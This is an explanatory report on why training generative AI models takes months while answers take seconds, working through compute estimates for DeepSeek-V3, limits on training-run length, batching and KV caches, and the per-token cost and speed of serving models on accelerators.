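# Training and serving generative AI models: cost, speed and control

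## What it means to train a model and to serve it

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or other material on request. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Developers produce the weights by training, a computation over huge collections of examples that takes weeks or months on many specialised chips. The weights are saved in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can get an answer from the model within seconds. A company with enough hardware can answer requests from a large part of the world's population.

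OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). A handful of trained models serve all of them.

A model is therefore slow and expensive to train but almost free to copy. Each answer it gives costs little, but that cost recurs with every use. This raises the questions of why training is so much slower and more expensive than answering, what it costs to serve a model to a large public, and who controls what those people are served.

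### From the training run to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is usually to predict the next token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, which is often part of a word. Any grammar or chemistry the model learns comes from a vast number of these small adjustments, rather than from rules or facts entered by hand. Developers then train the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

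All this takes compute, which means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. Engineers count the calculation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and run it on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs and TPUs. The *Report* estimates that the compute, data and specialised labour needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars.

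A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Running these fixed weights to produce an output is called inference. Serving means running inference as a service for users, with the hardware and software this requires.

When someone asks a chat application a question, the application sends it to a data centre, usually along with the earlier part of the conversation and some standing instructions that the user never sees. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the handling of a request to a large language model (LLM) into three stages. First, the request waits until the hardware has room for it. Next comes prefill, in which the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the last stage, decode, the model writes the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next,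 until it produces a special marker that ends the answer. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the system stores intermediate results from the earlier tokens in a KV cache, a working memory for that one conversation, and reuses them (*LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*, 2026).

None of these steps changes the weights; only the KV cache grows. If one user tells a chatbot that the sky is green, that does not affect its answers to the next user. Some products appear to remember people between conversations, normally by storing notes or old messages and adding them to the prompt as text. A developer may also collect conversations and train on them later, but that is a new round of training and produces a new weights file, which then has to replace the old one.

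Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so machines that hold the same weights can serve users without coordinating. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls replication the most straightforward way to scale a service. The operator puts identical instances of the model on more accelerators, and each instance handles its requests independently. Training does not allow this, because all the chips are working on one set of weights and must keep merging their adjustments. Some operators do link their serving machines by assigning prefill to one pool of hardware and decode to another, an arrangement that *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes. The first pool must then send the working memory of each conversation to the second, but that data concerns only one user's text, and transferring it doesn't change the weights in either pool.

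### Copying the file and running it

Copying a trained model is fast and cheap. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the American company Meta released for anyone to download, has about 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they make a 16-gigabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second carries in about 13 seconds. A model with a trillion weights would take a little under half an hour on the same connection. The disk space and electricity cost very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a leading system.

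Serving a model requires keeping a copy of it in the memory of one or more accelerators, which it occupies even when there are no requests. During a request, each decode step reads the model's weights and the KV cache, as *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) describes, and the next token requires another reading. In mixture-of-experts models, only a fraction of the weights, called the active parameters, is used to produce any given token. This saves a lot of computation, but the operator generally still has to keep the other weights loaded because the next token may need them.

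At OpenAI's conference in October 2025, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called compute a "critical bottleneck", according to Geekflare's *From GPT-5 Pro to Sora 2*. OpenAI is raising money for data centres, so it has some reason to stress this. Still, it already had the weights and could have copied them for almost nothing, so more copies would not have relieved the shortage of hardware.

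Ordinary software is as cheap to copy as a trained model, but the costs of running them differ. A word processor runs mostly on the buyer's own computer, so the seller pays nothing extra if the buyer writes a longer letter. Online services are closer to AI because they also run on the company's machines, but a news site can prepare a page once and send it to a million readers. A model computes almost every answer afresh, and a longer answer takes more computing. Small models can run on a laptop or phone, in which case the user supplies the hardware and electricity, much as with a word processor.

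A human expert, unlike a trained model, cannot be copied. A radiologist needs ten years or more of education, and a hospital that wants a second one must wait for another person to complete the same education. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton supplied terms for this difference in 2022, and *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) takes them up. A computation is "mortal" if the values it has learned are useful only on the particular hardware that learned them. It is "immortal" if the same weights can run on a different machine, and in that case, in Hinton's words, "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies." Hinton meant the distinction for computers, but a radiologist's knowledge is plainly mortal in this sense.

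*The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which proposes a different way of training, suggests that giving up the ability to copy a program to millions of devices could save substantial energy. The models that companies serve today all keep that ability, which has two other drawbacks. A served model does not learn from users as it serves them, whereas a radiologist learns from each patient. Every copy of a model also has the same weights and therefore the same faults, unlike the radiologists in a department.

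### Copies, streams and two kinds of speed

In hardware terms, a copy of a model is one duplicate of its weights, loaded on accelerators and ready to run. A stream is one conversation or task in progress. Writers on AI often speak of "millions of copies" of a model at work, by which they usually mean streams. A million simultaneous conversations need far fewer than a million copies, because the serving software batches many streams together on each copy. *Simulate Before You Scale* describes a step in which a single pass through the model produces one token for every stream in the decode phase. Each stream needs its own KV cache, so accelerator memory limits how many streams a copy can take on. A large service runs many copies behind a shared router, which sends each new request to one of them.

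Agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks over a long period with little supervision, are easy to mistake for separate copies of the model. OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots in September 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that each dot is always on and gets its own cloud computer for web tasks. That computer is used to browse websites, while the model's weights can sit on accelerators elsewhere that are serving many other people at the same time.

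Speed also has two meanings here, and they can pull in opposite directions. Latency is how long one user waits. Throughput is how many tokens the hardware produces per second for all users together. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) splits latency further, into the time to the first token, which is what people mostly notice as responsiveness, and the interval between one token and the next. For an answer of *n* tokens the whole wait is then roughly

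wait = time to first token + (*n* − 1) × interval between tokens

The same survey defines throughput as the number of output tokens produced per unit of time across all concurrent requests. It also defines a stricter measure, goodput, which counts only the output that arrives within a promised latency. An operator can have high throughput but low goodput if the machines produce many tokens and most of them arrive late.

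A hypothetical copy of a model that serves 50 streams at 20 tokens a second each has a throughput of 1,000 tokens a second, but a user waits about 15 seconds for a 300-token answer. If the operator cuts the batch to five streams on the same hardware, each might get 60 tokens a second. The answer then takes five seconds, but total throughput falls to 300 tokens a second.

Companies charge more for faster responses. At its September 2026 conference, OpenAI offered an "Ultrafast" tier of its GPT-6 Astra model at up to eight times the standard speed, or 300 tokens a second, for six times the standard price. These figures, reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* by the Chinese technology account 赛博禅心 (2026), imply a standard speed of about 40 tokens a second. We can't tell from the price alone how much of it covers extra hardware and how much reflects what impatient customers will pay.

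The figures for how many people use ChatGPT come from OpenAI itself. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and over 900 million in February 2026. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them on paid consumer or business plans. The one billion users it announced in June 2026 are not directly comparable because that figure counts monthly users, a looser measure.

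In a count of weekly users, someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works with the chatbot all day. But even if 1.2 billion people each asked only one question a week, nearly 2,000 questions would arrive each second on average, and more at busy hours. Token counts are a better measure of the load on the hardware. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models, processed 8 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to Geekflare's account of that year's conference. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI put the figure at more than 15 billion.

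### Who stands between the weights and the user

Up to five parties can help produce a single answer. The developer trains the model and decides who may have the weights. The chip owner owns the accelerators that run a copy of the model. A cloud company rents out computing capacity, or runs the model itself and charges customers to use it; Amazon Web Services is one of the largest. Cloud companies often own their chips, but they also lease capacity from firms whose main business is installing and renting out accelerators. A reseller offers access to models it did not train, often from many developers under one account and one bill. The application maker builds the product that the user sees. It chooses the model, writes the standing instructions that precede every question, and can usually switch models without the user noticing.

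One company may play several of these roles. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and application maker. Other products involve more companies, and the user may not know which ones. Someone who asks a question inside the note-taking application Notion is using Notion's software, a developer's model, and hardware that may belong to neither company. OpenAI recently made one of these relationships visible with "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets users connect their OpenAI accounts to other companies' products (16 partners at the launch, by 赛博禅心's count) and use the allowance from their own ChatGPT plan there. Ordinarily the application maker would pay the developer for those tokens and recover the money from its customers.

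A company's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving its customers. For a company that sells a model's answers, the margin depends heavily on how many tokens it gets from each hour of accelerator time, because the accelerators have to be paid for however many tokens they produce.

Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, so a cloud company, a university or a hobbyist with a good enough machine can serve it without sending each request to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that open-weight models cannot be recalled once they are released, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself or lets chosen partners host them under contract, and application makers work with whatever version they are given.

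## Calculation: why training takes months and an answer takes seconds

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Newer models have overtaken it, but it is a useful example because few developers publish as much about how they train and serve a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives the number of weights, the amount of training text and the hours of chip time. With these figures, we can calculate how much more arithmetic a training run takes than an answer, and how much adding chips could reduce the difference in time.

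### Two operations per weight, or six

To process a token, a language model turns it into a list of numbers, multiplies these by its weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates that a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* FLOP for every token it reads or writes. In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* counts only the weights active for that token.

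Training begins with the same forward pass, which produces a prediction. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight contributed to the error. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show why this backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. Each multiplication in the forward pass has two inputs, the weights of a layer and the numbers arriving from the layer before. The algorithm needs to know how the error depends on the weights, so that it can adjust them, and how it depends on the incoming numbers, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each of these takes a multiplication as large as the original. The total is 2*N* forward and 4*N* backward, and for a training text of *D* tokens

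training compute ≈ 6*ND* FLOP

A model in use takes 2*N* operations per token. Dividing the training operations by this figure cancels *N*, so a training run takes as much arithmetic as reading or writing 3*D* tokens, whatever the size of the model.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 500-token answer takes 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, not counting the prompt. Training therefore took as much computation as writing about 89 billion such answers, or 44 trillion tokens in total.

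That is a huge number for one user but a modest one for a large service. At 15 billion tokens a minute, the load OpenAI reported for its API earlier in 2026, a service would process 44 trillion tokens in about two days. OpenAI's models differ from DeepSeek's and may have longer training texts, but that would increase the two days only in proportion.

The 6*N* rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues count it separately because it grows with the length of the text. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the total at about 250 billion FLOP per training token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the rule, and attention presumably accounts for most of the difference. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues,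 attention takes as much computation as everything else once the text has about twelve times as many tokens as that list has numbers. For DeepSeek-V3 that point comes at about 86,000 tokens, and the model accepts up to 128,000. The formula is based on an older design of attention than DeepSeek's, so this is only a rough guide, but with very long inputs 2*N* could leave out more than half of the computation.

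### Checking the count against the clock

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final stage, in which it learned to follow instructions and reason better. The total of 2.788 million hours, spread over 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, comes to about 57 days.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people have doubted these figures. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of similar ability, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on better chips. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, so it needs about 11 times as much arithmetic per training token as DeepSeek-V3. Both models were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and Llama also took about 11 times as many GPU-hours.

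The implied chip speed is also believable, at roughly 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip for DeepSeek's main training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the H100's theoretical maximum as 2,000 trillion at the low precision DeepSeek used for most of the work. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips, so DeepSeek would have needed less than a fifth of that maximum. The claim therefore doesn't depend on improbable engineering, though this doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported its tokens and hours correctly.

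At the same speed, one chip would finish the arithmetic for a 500-token answer in about a tenth of a second. Real answers take longer because the weights do not fit on one chip, so the model has to run across many, and it must finish each token before starting the next. Zhao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on speed for a system with network links of 50 gigabytes a second. In each layer, the chips must send every token's numbers to the experts, the groups of weights chosen for that token, and then collect the results. With two small batches taking turns, they calculate that this traffic takes 242 microseconds a layer. Across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, that is 14.76 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer takes at least seven seconds. With a much faster type of connection, they calculate a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second, which they describe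 as purely theoretical.

Training takes 89 billion times as much arithmetic as an answer, but only about 700,000 times as long. This is mainly because the training text already exists, so many tokens can be processed at once. DeepSeek's cluster processed about 3.2 million tokens a second. A model answering a user has to generate each token before it can start on the next.

### Why more chips do not bring training down to seconds

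Developers can speed up training by using more chips, up to a point. If 2,048 chips take 57 days, twice as many would ideally take about 28. The gain is limited because each update to the model's weights must start from the weights that the previous update produced.

In each step, the chips process a batch, here a group of text passages rather than users' streams, and combine the results into one update. Early in the run, DeepSeek raised its batch from 3,072 to 15,360 passages of up to about 4,000 tokens each, so a full batch held a little over 60 million tokens. The run needed roughly 240,000 updates, one after another, at about 20 seconds each.

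More chips can shorten each step, or they can process larger batches so that the run needs fewer steps. Larger batches help only while the extra text still improves the update. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes the critical batch size as the largest at which doubling the batch still roughly halves the number of steps. Beyond it, the estimate of which way to move the weights is already good, and more text merely confirms it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote a formula for this that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

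progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch ÷ actual batch)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half of the greatest possible progress. A batch ten times as large makes 91 per cent of it, so the developer uses ten times the text and computing for less than twice the progress.

The critical batch size rises as the model improves, because a good model's remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample. It therefore makes sense to enlarge the batch during a run, as DeepSeek did. Kaplan and colleagues found an ideal batch of one to two million tokens for the largest models they could train in 2020. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a later formula, based on measurements by Zhang and colleagues, that puts the critical batch at 22.91 × *D*⁰·⁴⁷ tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3's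 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 35 million. The paper applies the formula only up to 152 billion tokens, so this is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that DeepSeek was near or past the point of diminishing returns. The formula also implies that doubling the training text multiplies the critical batch by only about 1.4, so longer runs need more updates in sequence, even with unlimited hardware.

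The layers also have to run in order, forwards and then backwards. In the simplified model of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, each of *L* layers needs two multiplications in each direction, and each multiplication takes at least some minimum time *t*, which they put at nine microseconds including the network delay. With a batch of *b* tokens, no training run can be shorter than

4*Lt* × *D*/*b*

DeepSeek-V3's figures give a minimum training time of about nine minutes. Its real layers contain more than two multiplications in sequence, so the true minimum must be longer. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, a nine-minute run would need around 18 million chips.

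It would not come near that efficiency, because the chips have to merge their adjustments before any of them can take the next step. Splitting the work more finely also leaves each chip with less arithmetic for every byte it sends or fetches. DeepSeek had this problem with only 2,048 chips. Communication between machines took about as much time as calculation until its engineers overlapped the two, and even then they reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

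Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in a three-month training run, H100s begin to lose much of their efficiency above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 6,000 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Above roughly 10³¹ FLOP, the run becomes impossible at any efficiency. In their formula, the efficient limit is proportional to the square of the time allowed, so for a one-day run it falls to around 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used. The one-day figure assumes a batch of four million tokens. DeepSeek's much larger batch would relax the limit, probably allowing a run of DeepSeek-V3's size to finish efficiently in hours.

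These estimates depend heavily on how fast the useful batch size grows with the size of the run. Under a more generous assumption from earlier DeepSeek work, the limit for efficient three-month runs rises to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The model also doesn't account for chip failures. Money may well limit the largest runs first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

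Engineers have found ways to cut the data traffic between chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes Streaming DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips synchronise one part of the weights at a time while training continues. This makes it easier to train over slow connections between distant sites, but the groups still have to work through a long series of updates.

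### Why developers choose runs of months

By these calculations, a developer with enough chips could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in far less than 57 days. Developers with more chips mostly train larger models instead, and let training run for as long as they consider the wait worthwhile.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has training times for 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release. Training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and the rest to more and better chips.

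There is an economic reason why this cannot go on for long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who wants a finished model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but starting later means buying better ones for the same money. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate *g* per year, a run that starts at time *S* and ends at *T* gets an amount of compute proportional to

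e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

The developer gets the most from a run of length 1/*g*. If only chips improve, at the article's estimated rate, the best length is about 3.6 years. Better training methods are another reason to wait, since a run may be stuck with the methods it began with. Including them shortens the best length to 1.2 years. If the developer's budget is also growing, the best length falls to 6.5 months, or 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run.

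Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation, assuming faster progress in methods and leaving out the effect of growing budgets. It found that the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. If training times keep growing as they have, training runs for the largest models will reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who want more compute will have to get it from more or better chips.

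Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer renting a small share of a cloud company's chips should wait until just before its deadline and then train very briefly on a great many chips. The largest developers cannot easily do this because their runs would take up most of the available capacity.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the theory with data. A commenter there defends an upper limit of about a year but concedes that developers probably don't decide this way, and mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and customers they lose by releasing it later. The commenter gives 90 days as a typical length for recent large runs, citing Llama 3. This account of how companies decide when to stop seems more realistic, and it also leads to runs of months, since a rival can release a better model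 in the meantime.

### Long answers, and answers inside training

A short answer takes seconds, but reasoning models write long passages of working before they reply, and Zhao and colleagues note that such models depend on this length for their ability. At 67 tokens a second, 30,000 tokens of working take seven and a half minutes. Agents run longer still, because they repeatedly write, use a tool and read the result. An agent writing at that speed for eight hours without a pause would produce about 1.9 million tokens. By the 2*N* rule, training DeepSeek-V3 took as much computation as about 23 million of these eight-hour runs. The agent's long context would increase its computation several times over, but training would still take far more.

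Text generation has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model uses inference to write many attempts at a task. A program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek spent less than 0.2 per cent of its reported hours on the final stage of training, which included some reinforcement learning. Developers of reasoning models have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

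The operation count gives a rough idea of how much of this compute is used for writing. Writing a token takes 2*N* FLOP and training on it takes 6*N*, so writing makes up a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every attempt, and 57 per cent if it trains on only one in four. Writing's share of chip time is probably larger. A chip that writes text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching data from memory, which Zhao and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck, and its arithmetic units are partly idle.

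Reinforcement learning is also harder to speed up with more chips. An update that uses a 30,000-token attempt can't start until the model has finished writing it, which takes several minutes. A whole update in DeepSeek's main training takes about 20 seconds. A thousand of these reinforcement learning updates, one after another, would take more than five days, however many chips the developer had. Some training systems let one group of chips keep writing attempts while another updates the weights, but the attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

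### What the operation count leaves out

Running a model takes memory as well as arithmetic. The 2*N* rule uses DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, but the operator has to keep all 671 billion in memory, which takes 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. The KV cache adds about 70 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes another 7 gigabytes. The same conversation with Llama 3.1 405B would need about 52 gigabytes of cache. Two models that need the same number of operations can therefore differ a good deal in how many users each machine can serve.

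The count also leaves out the time chips sit idle. A training run can keep its chips busy day and night, but a service has to keep some in reserve for busy hours and pay for them while they are idle. Training loses time to failures. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, an earlier language model, which records that the company could not train on 128 machines for more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to find and fix by hand. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier state of the model during the main training, but a developer that does has to pay to process the same tokens twice.

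A successful run also depends on earlier experiments. DeepSeek values its 2.788 million GPU hours at 5.576 million dollars, assuming a rental price of two dollars an hour. It says this figure excludes its earlier research and its tests of different designs and data, but does not say how much those cost.

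## Engineering models: how one copy answers many people at once

The number of operations needed to produce an answer is a poor guide to its cost. While a model generates text, its chip spends most of the time fetching weights from memory, leaving the arithmetic units idle. Operators use this idle time to answer other people, so one copy of a model can serve dozens or even thousands of conversations at once.

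### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Suppose someone pastes a 5,000-token report into a chatbot and asks for a summary. During prefill, the chip fetches the first layer's weights from memory, multiplies them by the numbers that represent all 5,000 tokens, and goes on to the next layer. Because it fetches each layer's weights only once for the whole prompt, it does thousands of operations for every byte it fetches. The wait for the first token therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

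Prefill also fills the KV cache. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to find the relevant earlier tokens, then draws on those tokens' values. Keys and values stay the same however the text continues, so the chip can store them for reuse. The chapter *All About Transformer Inference* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that without the cache, most of the work of writing *n* tokens would grow with *n*² instead of *n*.

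Decode uses the weights much less efficiently because each pass handles a single token. The chip still has to fetch all the weights (or all the active ones, in a mixture-of-experts model). It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, then fetches them all again for the next token.

A modern accelerator can do several hundred operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. On Google's TPU v5e chip, according to the textbook, a pass must process about 240 tokens before the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Many prompts are longer than that, but during decode a single user supplies only one token per pass.

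Batching brings the number up. The chip fetches a layer's weights once and applies them to the next token of every stream in the batch. Each stream has its own KV cache, however, and the chip has to read all of them too. As long as the arithmetic takes less time than the reading, one step of decode takes at least

time per step = (size of weights + streams × size of one KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

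Every stream gets one new token per step. An extra stream adds only its own cache to the data read at each step, and for short texts this cache is far smaller than the weights.

### What one chip can do

This example uses a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, running on a single Nvidia H200 that rents for an assumed $3 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists 141 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second and 1,979 trillion operations per second at this precision. Nvidia advertises twice as many operations, but that figure applies only to weights with zeros in a particular pattern.

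With one stream, the chip reads 70 gigabytes for each token, which takes 14.6 milliseconds. The user gets about 69 tokens a second, at about $12 per million tokens. The arithmetic for a token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

The weights leave 71 gigabytes of memory for KV caches. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of this size, stores eight sets of keys and values for each token in each of its 80 layers, with 128 numbers in each key and value. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the total as 160 kibibytes per token at one byte per number. A stream with 5,000 tokens of text therefore needs about 0.8 gigabytes, and 86 such streams fit. With that many streams, the chip has to read nearly all its memory at each step, which takes 29 milliseconds.

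| Streams | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens | Arithmetic capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 | $12.15 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 61 | 614 | $1.36 | 4% |
| 40 | 47 | 1,868 | $0.45 | 13% |
| 86 | 34 | 2,939 | $0.28 | 21% |

(The first row leaves out the lone user's own cache, which would cost about one token a second.)

Going from one stream to 86 cuts the cost about 43-fold and halves each user's speed. Most of the saving comes from the first ten streams, which cut the cost to a ninth with a slowdown users would hardly notice. Increasing the streams from 40 to 86 cuts the cost by only a little over a third and slows everyone down by more than a quarter.

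Each token requires reading the stream's own 0.8 gigabytes, which costs about $0.14 per million tokens, half of the final price. Streams can't share this reading, so a larger batch doesn't reduce its cost. Putting more people in a batch therefore doesn't let an operator offer a much cheaper service to those who are willing to wait.

The cost also depends heavily on the length of the text. With 50,000 tokens in each conversation, only eight streams fit and the cost rises to about $2.94 per million tokens. For this reason, model designers have worked hard to shrink the cache. Llama 2 13B, an older and much smaller Meta model, keeps 40 sets of keys and values per layer, so at two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that if eight TPU chips had enough memory to run 240 streams of this model, they could generate at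 most 964 tokens a second, or 4,529 if the cache were a fifth of the size.

The example's assumptions favour the operator. It fills almost all the memory, leaving no room for the serving software, and assumes the full advertised bandwidth. At 75 per cent of that bandwidth, which is more realistic, the cost would be $0.38. The example also assumes that every place in the batch is always taken, and it leaves out the cost of reading the prompts. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, estimates a similar cost for a 70-billion-parameter model, about $0.29 per million tokens at $2.60 an hour, before overheads. For the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed but only 80 gigabytes of memory, it estimates more than $0.69, even though the chip is cheaper to rent, because fewer caches fit. These estimates come from a vendor's sales article, but its explanation for the difference agrees with the calculation.

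### Keeping the batch full

Conversations start at different times and vary in length. In the simplest kind of server, a batch of requests starts together and the next batch waits until the longest answer is finished, so more and more places in the batch go unused as shorter answers end. Continuous batching avoids this by giving each finished answer's place to a waiting request at the next step.

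Reiner Pope, a former Google engineer who now runs the chip start-up MatX, explains the timing in *Reiner Pope – The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), a lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. A large service starts a new step about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not the batch is full. A request that just misses one step waits for the next, so it gets its token within about 40 milliseconds. The interval is roughly the time a chip takes to read its whole memory once. A longer interval would help little, since each step needs to read the weights only once.

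Unpredictable answer lengths also waste memory. If a server reserves space for the longest possible answer, much of that space stays empty. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) borrows a solution from operating systems. Its software, vLLM, divides the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory and assigns a new block only when a stream needs it, so more streams fit on the same chip. In the paper's tests, vLLM produced two to four times as many tokens as the best existing systems, with the same waiting times. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) already describes the method as an industry norm.

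### Erdil's model of speed and cost

On a single chip, operators can trade speed for cost only by changing the batch size, which in the example at most doubles the speed. They can go faster by spreading a copy over several chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how much faster, and at what cost. Ege Erdil also co-wrote the estimates of how far more chips can shorten a training run.

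His model has four constraints: how fast the chips do arithmetic, how fast they read memory, how fast they send data to each other, and the fixed delays that occur however little data they send. A chip can calculate with one set of weights while it fetches the next, so only the slower of those two counts. Sending data comes on top, because Erdil assumes that the chips can't do anything else in the meantime:

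time per token = fixed delays + sending time + the longer of reading time and arithmetic time

The cost of a token is this time multiplied by the rent for all the chips and divided by the number of streams. For a given model and type of chip, a program tries many batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the work, and keeps the fastest combination at each cost. These combinations form a frontier, on which an operator can't serve its users faster without paying more per token.

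The fixed delays limit speed even with unlimited chips. When chips share the work of a layer, they have to merge their results before they can continue, and Erdil counts four merges per layer. By his figures, each merge takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus about 4 to start the calculation. A model with 80 layers therefore spends about 3.5 milliseconds per token on delays alone, which limits it to about 290 tokens a second. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, without these delays an operator could keep quadrupling the speed for each doubling of the cost.

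Erdil gets his scaling results from a simpler version, in which chips can send any amount of data instantly but still have to wait for each merge. The wait grows with the square root of the number of chips. Adding chips therefore helps at first, because each has fewer weights to read, and then begins to slow the model down. At the best number of chips, the shortest possible time per token is roughly proportional to

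layers^(2/3) × (size of weights ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

Doubling the bandwidth makes the model only 26 per cent faster, since the cube root of two is about 1.26. Larger models usually have more layers as well as bigger layers. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the model's size, the time per token grows with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. These rules apply to short texts and to models that use all their weights for every token. With long texts, reading the KV caches takes most of the time, so bandwidth matters more.

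The simple version's predictions are close to measured speeds. Pope and other Google engineers measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of the company's PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two, given the 4 milliseconds of the smallest. Groq's chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The cube-root rule predicts that they are 2.9 times as fast, and Erdil reports two to three times.

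Erdil also compares his model with commercial services in 2024. Fireworks, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips, served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for $0.20 per million tokens, and the 70B version at about 150 tokens a second for $0.90 per million. The upper limits in the simple version of Erdil's model are 966 and 234 tokens a second, so Fireworks reached about 41 and 64 per cent of the theoretical maximum, which is reasonable for a company that also has to keep its prices down.

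With all four constraints, Erdil's model no longer fits so easily. It implies that no one could serve Llama 3 70B as fast as Fireworks did at that price if Llama wrote one token at a time, even with each weight stored in one byte. Erdil concludes that Fireworks must have used speculative decoding, which lets a model produce several tokens in one pass, or something similar. That is plausible, but he concedes that providers may have faster communication software than he assumed. This comparison is weaker evidence for his model than the scaling results are.

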